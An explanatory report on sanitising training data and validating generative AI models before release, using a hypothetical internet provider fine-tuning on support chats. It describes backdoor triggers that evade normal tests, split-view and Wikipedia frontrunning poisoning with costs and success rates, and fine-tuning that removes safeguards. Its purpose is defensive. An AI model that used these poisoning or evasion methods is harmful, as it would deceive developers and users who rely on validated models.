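# Data sanitisation and model validation before releasing a generative AI system

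## What the two controls are and what they guard against

Data sanitisation means finding unwanted items in a dataset and removing, replacing or repairing them before a developer trains a model on it. Model validation means testing a trained model against stated criteria before release to decide whether it is fit for its intended use. Developers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound or program code on request, use both as security and safety controls.

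The main dangers are poisoning and memorisation. Poisoning is when somebody adds or alters training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Memorisation is when the model stores particular training items, word for word or nearly so, and people can recover them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for language model applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), the 2026 list includes data and model poisoning, and its second-ranked risk is sensitive information disclosure, which memorisation can cause.

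### From pretraining to release

A generative model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. During training, a language model predicts what comes next in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring the prediction slightly closer to the real text. After many such steps, the weights encode grammar, facts, habits of style and some whole passages, in a form that people cannot read.

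Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. Developers usually collect the data for it from the web, in amounts too large for anyone to read through. All training after that is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which people or another model score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer then releases the model, either by offering it as a service or by publishing the weights for others to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and other people often fine-tune it after release.

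Sanitisation comes before each training stage, once for every new dataset. Validation comes between the last change to the weights and release. *ATLAS* (2020) is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its July 2026 release follows much the same order, with sanitisation under data preparation and validation under model evaluation. MITRE also lists both under maintenance, since some models keep taking in new data after release.

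A test result holds only for the weights that the developer tested, so a supplier's good results do not apply to a version that a customer has fine-tuned. MITRE warns that fine-tuning can remove alignment, the safe and intended behaviour that a model learned in earlier training, and recommends a comprehensive plan for testing the updated model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with other governments' agencies, calls for revalidating a model each time new data goes into it.

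### A company with 200,000 support conversations

A hypothetical internet provider wants an automated assistant for its customers. It downloads an open-weight language model that another developer has pretrained and post-trained, then fine-tunes it on 200,000 past conversations between customers and support staff. It must then decide whether to release the fine-tuned model on its website.

The conversations are full of names, addresses and account numbers. Customers wrote much of the text, so people outside the company have influenced its training data. The company can sanitise this data but not the data that the original developer used, because, as OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out, nobody can apply quality control to training data retroactively once a model has been trained. There is also little to inspect in the downloaded model itself. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues,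 2025), a MITRE report on securing systems that contain AI, says that most organisations will acquire their language models from outside with little or no means of determining the risk. The company's validation therefore has to account for both sets of training data, although the company has seen only its own.

### Neighbouring terms

In information security, data sanitisation also has an older meaning, which is overwriting or destroying storage media so that nobody can recover the files. This removes data, whereas sanitisation before training produces a dataset that the developer means to keep and use. If the internet provider wiped the laptop it had used to prepare the conversations, it would have sanitised the laptop in the older sense, but the model would still contain whatever it had learned from the conversations.

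The word has a third use for systems already in operation. Google's *Controls*, the list of defences in the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), has entries for "validation and sanitization" of inputs and of outputs. These block hostile requests to the model and insecure answers from it. They can stop a leaked address from reaching a user, but they don't remove it from the model's weights.

Verification is a check that a thing matches its specification or its record. MITRE's entry "Verify AI Artifacts" is a plain case: the user computes a cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and compares it with the published one. The internet provider can establish in this way that it has downloaded exactly the file that the publisher released. If the publisher's model was poisoned from the start, the checksum will match all the same. Validation is about how the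 model behaves, and for that somebody has to run it. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", a portion of data that they hold back for tuning a model during training. Good results on it are no evidence of fitness for release.)

Monitoring begins once users have the system. MITRE covers it in the same entry as validation and recommends watching for drift, a gradual change in the training data or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, as a possible sign of tampering. Planning for validation and monitoring separately is still worthwhile, because users may already have encountered a fault the tests missed by the time monitoring catches it, and a developer who has published the weights cannot recall them.

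### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines poisoning as modifying a dataset or its labels to embed a weakness in the model that may be hard to detect and becomes active later. The weakness is usually a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a mark in a picture, and MITRE's *Insert Backdoor Trigger* adds that people may be unable to perceive it.

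In an OWASP example, an intruder adds photographs of houses to the training data of a missile's camera system and labels them as fighter planes. A good test set may well expose this, because houses are ordinary input. But if the intruder mislabels only houses with a white cross on the door, the test set will contain no such houses and the system will pass. The intruder can later paint a cross on a real house to make the system mistake it for a plane. Similarly, an intruder could plant exchanges in the support conversations in which staff cancel the bill whenever a customer uses a certain odd phrase. A model trained on them would answer ordinary billing questions correctly but promise a free month to anyone who used the phrase.

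Poisoning can also work without a trigger. OWASP calls this sabotage. The model fails on regular inputs, so testers find the problem fairly easily. MITRE records one such case, Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Users coordinated to feed it abusive language, it began to produce similar language towards others, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch. A backdoor produces no such public failure. There is no code to review, people can't interpret the weights by reading them, and testers typically use normal cases, which OWASP identifies as the blind spot.

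A downloaded model may also be poisoned. MITRE grades the publishing of poisoned datasets as "Demonstrated" and the publishing of poisoned models as "Realized", its grade for techniques that attackers have used in real attacks. The entry for poisoned models covers model files that run malicious code on the user's computer as well as models with manipulated behaviour. An incident that MITRE lists from 2025, on the model repository Hugging Face, involved malicious code. It is good evidence that people upload hostile files, but much weaker evidence that language models with hidden backdoors are widespread.

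### Memorisation

Suppose one customer of the internet provider had a long dispute about a house move, and thirty messages contain her new address and telephone number. After fine-tuning, a stranger types her name and asks where the engineer should go, and the model produces the address. The model reproduced details that appeared often in its training data, even though the messages were genuine, staff had handled them properly and nobody had attacked the data. *Sanitisation of Ingested Data*, an entry in the control catalogue of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that a model can memorise sensitive data from training or from its users, and may then leak it to unauthorised people who query it.

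Memorisation is a failure when the memorised item is private, secret or somebody else's property. It can also be useful, as when a support assistant recites the company's cancellation terms word for word.

Kressel and colleagues recommend strict caution before a model has been tested. They reason that if a model running on an organisation's own machines does not change during exposure to sensitive information, nothing can leak from it as a direct result. If it does change, the organisation must assume that the information is now part of the model and treat the model itself as sensitive. This is a handling rule, not a measurement, and it surely overstates what most models retain of most documents. It is still a sensible starting position for the internet provider, whose model weights deserve the same protection as the conversations from the moment fine-tuning begins.

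### Why one check does not cover both

Someone adds a poisoned item to the data to influence the model, whereas a memorised item may be legitimate, accurate and useful. Most of the practical differences between the two follow from this.

Searching for poisoned data means looking for anomalies, which an attacker may have tried to make look ordinary. A customer's address is normal in a support conversation, so a tool that looks for anomalies is unlikely to flag it. The remedies also differ. If the company finds a planted conversation, it will want to delete all of it and probably look for others from the same source. If it finds an address, it can blank out that line and keep the rest of the conversation, which is still a good example of how to handle a house move.

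Memorised conversations and backdoors are also hard to test for in different ways. The company can check for memorised conversations by comparing the model's output with its own 200,000 records, but a tester looking for a backdoor does not know the trigger, or whether there is one. For the downloaded model, the company usually has neither the original training data to compare against nor knowledge of any triggers planted in it.

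### How the published catalogues word the controls

Organisations often work from public lists of controls, and auditors check against them. MITRE's list has the two entries whose names are closest to the usual terms. "Sanitize Training Data" begins "Detect and remove or remediate poisoned training data", and also recommends a filter on incoming data and a content policy against unwanted material such as some explicit or offensive language. "Validate AI Model" calls for "testing for backdoor triggers, potential for data leakage, or adversarial influence". The other catalogues divide the work differently. FINOS's *Data Poisoning* lists its pre-deployment control under a name that does not contain the word "validation".

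| Catalogue | Control on the data | What the data control covers | Nearest control on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Sanitize Training Data | Poisoned data; unwanted content | Validate AI Model |
| FINOS | Sanitisation of Ingested Data | Poisoned or sensitive data, including text that a running system retrieves | Quality Control and Red Teaming |
| Google | Training Data Sanitization | Poisoned or sensitive data in training and evaluation | Product Governance; Red Teaming |
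| OWASP | Data Quality Control | Poisoned samples | Continuous Validation |

(Red teaming is testing by people who play the part of an attacker.)

These differences could mislead a team that works from a checklist. MITRE's sanitising entry does not mention personal data, and leakage appears only in its validation entry. A team could follow the sanitising entry exactly, leave every customer's address in the conversations, and discover the problem only when testing the finished model. Google and FINOS include sensitive data from the start, and Google has a separate control, Privacy Enhancing Technologies, for reducing the use of personal data. OWASP's data control focuses on poisoning, but it is the only entry to warn that standard data quality checks look for honest mistakes and are not sufficient against deliberate changes.

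FINOS sets the most definite requirement. Anyone who takes in data for training, fine-tuning or conversion into embeddings (numerical representations that a system uses for search) must check it for sensitive or malicious content and reject, redact or flag for manual review whatever the check finds. But none of the four entries on data specifies how much of the unwanted material a check has to find, so a company could meet the FINOS requirement with a very poor filter.

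### Counting what a filter finds and misses

Two figures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of target items that the filter finds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

Suppose the internet provider has people read 1,000 of its conversations, and they find unwanted content in 20. The company then runs its filter on the same 1,000, and it flags 16 of the 20 (a recall of 80%) and 49 of the other 980 (a false-positive rate of 5%). About three quarters of the 65 flagged conversations are therefore harmless. If the proportions hold for all 200,000 conversations, the filter will find 3,200 unwanted ones, miss 800 and wrongly flag 9,800. At a minute each, one person would need about 217 hours to read all 13,000 flagged conversations.

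Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a filter that flagged nothing would classify 980 of every 1,000 conversations correctly (98%) but have zero recall.

A stricter setting usually catches more bad data but also flags more valid data, and both missed detections and false positives do harm. OWASP notes that false positives can remove rare but valid examples and so make the model less accurate. It suggests two thresholds, one for deleting examples that deviate strongly and a lower one for sending examples that deviate moderately to a person for investigation.

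The harm from the 800 missed conversations would also depend on what they contain. If they contain personal details, each one could leak separately, so removing any more of them helps somebody. If they are all copies of one planted exchange, they matter only if there are enough of them to create the backdoor, and in one set of experiments 250 documents were enough. By that figure, a filter with 80% recall would have removed most of the poisoned conversations and left the attack working.

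Recall is also far easier to measure for personal data than for poison. Readers can recognise an address and count how many the filter missed, but they may not recognise a poisoned conversation. The company can therefore measure recall only on poison whose location it already knows, such as examples in a public test dataset or ones it planted itself. OWASP recommends such tests but warns that sophisticated attackers can design samples to blend into normal data. Recall measured on known attacks is therefore likely to overstate how much of a new attack the filter would catch.

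## Choosing data sources and proving the data has not changed

Filters miss some poisoned items, so a developer should first limit who can add items to the dataset. This means choosing sources and starting a record of the data before anyone inspects its content. The developer can later use that record to show whether anyone has altered the data.

### Choosing sources and recording provenance

For any source, it helps to know who can change it and how soon somebody would notice. Only the internet provider's staff can edit its product manuals, but its 200,000 support conversations contain whatever customers typed. Suppose the company is also considering a public image dataset, to help the assistant recognise photographs of routers, and a copy of Wikipedia, for general knowledge. Anybody can edit Wikipedia, although volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes. The images may be hosted on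 thousands of websites that neither the company nor the dataset's publisher controls.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with two other American agencies and their counterparts in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. (The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice on revalidating models comes from the same text.) It recommends using authoritative sources where possible and recording each item's provenance, meaning where it came from and how anyone has changed it since. The record should be an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but cannot alter old ones. If the internet provider later finds a planted conversation, it can use the ledger to find everything else from the same customer account.

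The ledger also records later changes. For example, when staff blank out an address, they save the edited conversation as a new entry, describe the change and sign it. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, NSA advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

An append-only ledger is awkward for personal data because it keeps the original conversation, including the address. The guidance says that a developer may need to delete older material. One workable compromise is to delete the original text but keep the log entry and the conversation's hash.

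### What a hash proves

The internet provider can verify its downloaded model with a type of checksum called a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) code for an input of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code as the first. Hashing each conversation separately is worthwhile because a single hash for the whole dataset would show that something had changed but not which conversation. Hashes for all 200,000 conversations would take up only 6.4 megabytes.

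An intruder who can edit both the conversations and the list of hashes can recalculate the hashes to match the edited conversations. A digital signature prevents this. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for the list, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that list. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person sign the revisions they make.

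As with the downloaded model, a match proves only that the data has not changed since somebody calculated the hash, not that it was clean then. Developers should calculate hashes when they first collect the data, so that the check covers as much of the data's history as possible.

Hashes also have to cover the right content, and users have to check them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found failures of both kinds. The publishers of LAION-5B, a collection of image links and captions, released hashes of the text of each link and caption but not of the image, so a replaced image would have passed the check. Two older face datasets had image hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

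### Expired domains

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because the publisher cannot afford to store the pictures (those in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes) or does not have the right to distribute them. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the publisher looked at them. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the publisher and the user see different content.

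The researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets to see which had expired and what they would cost. For $60 a year, they could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, or roughly 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% and 0.10% respectively. Older datasets tend to be more exposed. Expired domains accounted for 6.48% of the data in PubFig, released in 2010, against 0.29% in one of the LAION sets from 2022. New datasets are also vulnerable. A buyer could have acquired 0.1% of COYO-700M for under $1,000 on the day it was released, because the publishers had spent nearly a year collecting it, which gave domains time to expire.

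To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. (Their server returned only an error message.)

The researchers then tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions alone, as a real attacker would have to. They then trained a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases, and it succeeded in more than 90% of cases when the aim was to have a harmless image classified as sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. This is strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but the researchers found no sign that anyone had carried it out when they searched two datasets for domains where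 both the owner and the images had changed.

As a defence, the researchers propose that the publisher include a SHA-256 hash of every image and that the download program discard any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets now have such hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared have no hashes.

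The check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed in some way, and resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to change its hash. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the images still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

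The internet provider can avoid repeating this loss by downloading the images once and training only on its own stored, hashed copy. This protects it from later changes, but not from images an attacker replaced before the download.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia forbids automated crawling of its live site and publishes downloadable snapshots instead. It makes a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in a predictable order over nearly a day. If a snapshot captures a false sentence, the sentence stays in that snapshot permanently, even if volunteers soon delete it from the site. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for deliberately adding false text shortly before an article is copied, so that the snapshot captures it before volunteers delete it.

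They estimated the risk from public records, without editing any articles. They could usually predict the moment of copying to within about half an hour, but allowed for an hour to be cautious. In Wikipedia's edit history, about 32% of reversions (edits that undo an earlier edit) took longer than an hour. They combined the prediction errors with the reversion times and calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles.

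That figure assumes an attacker could edit every article once, but Wikipedia would block the account before they finished. It is better understood as the average chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. An attacker interested in a few articles could try repeatedly, which would raise that chance.

Smaller Wikipedia editions are often more exposed, because their snapshots take less time and are easier to predict. Of the 35 other languages the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, since there is less other text to train on.

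Hashing does not help here, because the false sentence is in the official snapshot and the hash will match. The researchers propose two changes to the way Wikipedia makes snapshots:

- Copy the articles in random order. An attacker would then have to keep a false edit in place for the whole period of copying. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so with copying spread over 24 hours, about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be protected.
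- Hold each snapshot back before release and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

The two defences depend on somebody noticing the edit. An attacker could choose a neglected article, or make changes that look reasonable to a human reader and affect only the model. Carlini and colleagues reported the problem and both defences to Wikipedia.

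A company that uses a snapshot can also apply the second defence itself. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so the internet provider could wait a few days and then remove any text that editors deleted shortly after the snapshot.

### Why web crawls have neither defence

Common Crawl is a very large public archive of web pages that developers often use for pretraining. A hash can prove that a downloaded file matches Common Crawl's copy, but nobody reviewed the pages before Common Crawl copied them, so there is no trusted earlier version to compare with. Waiting a week to use the archive wouldn't help much, because the web has no group of editors who would correct it in that time. A large change to a page isn't a useful warning either, since website owners rewrite their pages for many legitimate reasons.

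Carlini and colleagues suggest checking for agreement between websites. For example, a developer might accept an image and caption only if the same pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control all of those sites. They leave the details to future work. NSA says that users of web-crawled data should rely on such methods, but gives no test results. The method would discard legitimate material that appears on only one site, and it favours repeated text, which a model is more likely to memorise.

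NSA's other advice is stricter. If an organisation cannot afford to check web-crawled data properly, the agencies recommend not using it until better ways of establishing trust exist. The internet provider can easily follow this because it can train on its own conversations. The developer of the model the provider downloaded probably could not, because pretraining takes more text than carefully edited sources can supply.

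### Sanitisation before every run, and certification

Poisoned items can remain in the data after all of these measures, so NSA also calls for regular sanitisation, especially before each training run, fine-tuning run or other process that changes the model's parameters. Its suggestions include searching for statistical anomalies, filtering, and adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. If the internet provider fine-tunes again next year with 50,000 new conversations, it should also recheck the old 200,000, because it may have learned of other attacks since the first check.

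The guidance describes filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribing precise methods as currently impractical. An organisation can therefore follow the guidance in full without knowing how much poisoned data remains.

NSA advises customers to consider requiring anyone who provides a dataset or a model to certify formally that it is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can sign it honestly. Evidence about the filtering is more useful, and NSA says that suppliers should ideally describe their methods and provide test results. A buyer could ask, for instance, how many deliberately planted examples the supplier's filter found, and of what kinds.

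| What to ask the supplier for | What the buyer can do with it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and collection dates | Check who could have edited each source | Which items the supplier took from it |
| Signed hashes from the time of collection | Confirm that nobody has changed the data since | Whether the data was clean at collection |
| A log of later changes | Trace a bad item to a person or a processing step | Changes that nobody logged |
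| A certificate of no known compromised data | Hold the supplier to it in a contract | Poison the supplier has not found |
| Filtering methods and test results | Estimate how much poison of a familiar kind got through | How the filter performs on new attacks |
| The same information for every earlier model in a model's lineage | Follow the training data back to the first pretraining run | Anything from a developer who does not answer |

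Lineage matters because many published models are modified versions of other models, and poisoning in an early model may carry over to those derived from it. The internet provider is unlikely to get answers to its own questions from the publisher of a free model. The NSA advises caution with any model that comes without assurances. The provider would have to depend more on its own tests for backdoors.

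### Training-data disclosures in 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to Slaughter and May, a law firm, the summary must appear on the developer's website and wherever the developer publicly distributes the model, by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The internet provider should therefore be able to find the summary on the page where it downloaded the weights.

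*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official form and the timetable. The form has sections on general information, data sources (public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data) and processing. The processing section covers limits on text and data mining and the removal of illegal content, so a developer can complete it without mentioning poisoning. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

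In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four published summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored all five against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, did best, with 93% for transparency. Phi-4's document got 33%. Its answer to the question about public data was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information. The researchers also found that the summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 gives no details of the earlier model from which it was modified. The scores measure how well the developers filled in a form, so a high score is not evidence that the data was clean.

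Many more summaries exist now. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes which had been published by August 2026. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that later that month the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published theirs. Developers who don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. But WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not audit the content itself, although it can act on complaints. A buyer should therefore treat a summary as the developer's own unaudited account.

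California has had a similar law, AB 2013, since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information, and whether the developer cleaned it and why. The topic of cleaning comes closest to a disclosure about sanitisation, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes early compliance as broad and vague. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Orr argues that even a fuller list would not explain how developers chose and processed the data. A buyer also cannot judge the risk of poisoning from such a list, because "publicly available internet sources" could mean a carefully checked archive or a list of links to expired domains.

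The summaries are still worth reading for the names of datasets. If a developer names one of the LAION collections, the buyer can ask whether it checked the image hashes when it downloaded the images.

The internet provider may have to publish a summary of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that AB 2013 also covers organisations that substantially modify a system for public use, and that fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does. The law would probably cover an assistant open to customers in California. The provider would then have to disclose when it collected the conversations, whether they include personal information and whether it cleaned them. xAI has challenged the law in court, but the appeal court had not published a decision by the end of November 2026, so the duty remains in force.

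## Filtering out low-quality, illegal and hazardous content

A page from a known source may still be unsuitable for training. It may consist mostly of menus and advertisements, contain illegal material, or explain accurately how to do something dangerous. Developers remove such content in stages, usually starting with the checks that need the least computation, because a web crawl is too large to run the most intensive checks on every page.

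### From web pages to training text

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb, a public dataset of English text, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. The researchers tested their choices by training small models on different versions of the data and comparing the models' average scores on eight standard tests. They measured text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

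The pipeline first drops web addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, then extracts the text from each remaining page. Common Crawl offers ready-made text versions, but these keep too many menus and other standard page elements. The FineWeb team instead extracted text from the original HTML with a program called trafilatura, and models trained on the resulting text performed better. In *Dolma* (2024), another public dataset, one early step removed about 70% of paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation.

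Next, a small program called fastText estimates which language each page is in. FineWeb keeps pages with an English score of at least 0.65, and according to *FineWeb2* (2025), about 40% of documents pass. Dolma used a lower threshold of 0.5, which still removed 61.7% of its data by size. The losses are far greater for other languages. In *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model, the language filter kept 19.2 million of the 2.3 billion documents in one Common Crawl snapshot, or 0.83%.

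Rule-based checks then measure the form of the text without interpreting it. The FineWeb team compared a better and a worse version of the same snapshot on more than 50 statistics and drew 16 possible rules from the differences. They trained models to test these rules and kept three. A page fails if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if 10% or more of its characters are in repeated lines, or if 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens in the test snapshot and raised the average score by about 1%. The team rejected a stricter rule from the older C4 dataset that deleted every line not ending in punctuation. It improved results on one test but removed about 30% of all tokens.

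Such rules suit articles better than conversations. Customers often type short lines without full stops, so the internet provider could lose much of its support data if it copied FineWeb's settings. It should test any rule on a sample of its own conversations first.

Finally, a learned quality classifier scores the text's content. To make FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, the team used the large language model Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a model that needs much less compute to imitate those ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored 3 or more. Models trained on the filtered pages improved from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions.

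| Stage | What it looks at | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist, text extraction, language filter and first quality rules | Web address, page code, language, repetition | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication within each snapshot | Near copies of the same page | 20 trillion |
| Further quality rules | Line length, punctuation, placeholder text and similar signs | 15 trillion |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | Educational value | 1.3 trillion |

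The classifier removes over 90% of the text that reaches it, so its threshold has a large effect. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering the minimum score from 3 to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens. The training examples matter too. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a classifier whose examples of good text came from a set of instructions with answers and a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Its developers kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. "Quality" here means resemblance to the text the developer chose as good, and Dolma's developers call such criteria "inherently ideological".

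These stages do little to remove hazardous knowledge. A clear, well-punctuated paper on altering a virus could pass all of them, as could a carefully written poisoned page.

### Building a content filter

A filter for hazardous content starts with a written policy that defines what to keep and what to remove. For example, the policy might keep an explanation of how vaccines work but remove laboratory instructions for making a virus more infectious. People, or a strong language model following the policy, then label a sample of documents. The developer uses part of the sample to train a classifier that takes little compute to run, and keeps the rest to measure recall and false positives.

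The sample should come from the data that the developer will filter. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, learned this when it built a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless examples. They compared six methods on these examples. The best method, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the policy and asking it to judge each document, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

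Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the entire dataset would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the small classifier. The two-step filter failed, as the model trained on its output did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, so they used the small classifier alone. They suggest that real web documents differed from the artificial ones. A high score on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on real data.

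The developer must then choose a threshold. Suppose it has a million pages, 2,000 of them hazardous, and a classifier that scores each page from 0 to 1. With invented but plausible figures, three settings might give these results:

| Remove pages scoring at least | Hazardous pages removed | Hazardous pages missed | Clean pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,200 (60%) | 800 | 998 (0.1%) |
| 0.5 | 1,700 (85%) | 300 | 9,980 (1%) |
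| 0.1 | 1,960 (98%) | 40 | 79,840 (8%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes about 18 clean pages for each extra hazardous page removed. Lowering it again to 0.1 removes about 269 clean pages for each extra hazardous one.

A second classifier can recover much of that loss. The developer sends the 81,800 pages that score at least 0.1, only about 8% of the data, to a stronger model, which correctly flags 95% of the hazardous pages it receives and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. The combined filter misses 138 hazardous pages and removes 7,984 clean ones, fewer of each than the 0.5 threshold alone.

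Checking for hazardous pages that the filter missed is harder. At a threshold of 0.1, 40 of the 918,200 remaining pages are hazardous, so a reviewer choosing pages at random would read about 23,000 on average to find one. Reading pages that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, but it won't reveal hazardous pages that the classifier scored close to zero.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of an open-weight model. The researchers came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Earlier safeguards for such models, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update to the model's weights.

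For safety, the researchers used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself, and it comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

#### The filter

The first stage was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. The researchers had a language model extract candidate terms from 15,231 of the papers, then check that each was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers. Documents with two or more of the remaining terms went to the second stage. The other 91.58% of the pretraining documents stayed in the dataset without further checks.

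The blocklist had a recall of 98%, but many of the documents it caught were harmless. Its precision was 58% on scientific papers and 44% on a test set that also included web pages. For the second stage, the researchers therefore used a classifier, which they made by fine-tuning a small language model called ModernBERT on 198,184 labelled documents. They set its threshold at 0.0105, so only documents with very low scores were kept. This removed 4.96% of documents in the last phase of training, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

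Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train one model.

#### The models and their scores

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific text and instructions. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they used only the blocklist throughout and removed every document it flagged. For the "weak filter" model, they used only the blocklist at first, then both filtering stages for the final mixture. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

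The researchers first had to fix the WMDP-Bio test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
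| Documents removed in main phase | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed in final phase | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Biological threat questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threat questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but still scored 9 or 10 points above chance when the options were shown, so either they retained some knowledge or they were still exploiting clues in the answers. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

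#### Further training and supplied information

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP-Bio papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. One of these safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text.

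The difference was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, when the circuit-breaking models quickly regained their knowledge of biological threats and the filtered models did not improve. The internet provider could therefore accidentally undo a circuit-breaking safeguard by training on support conversations.

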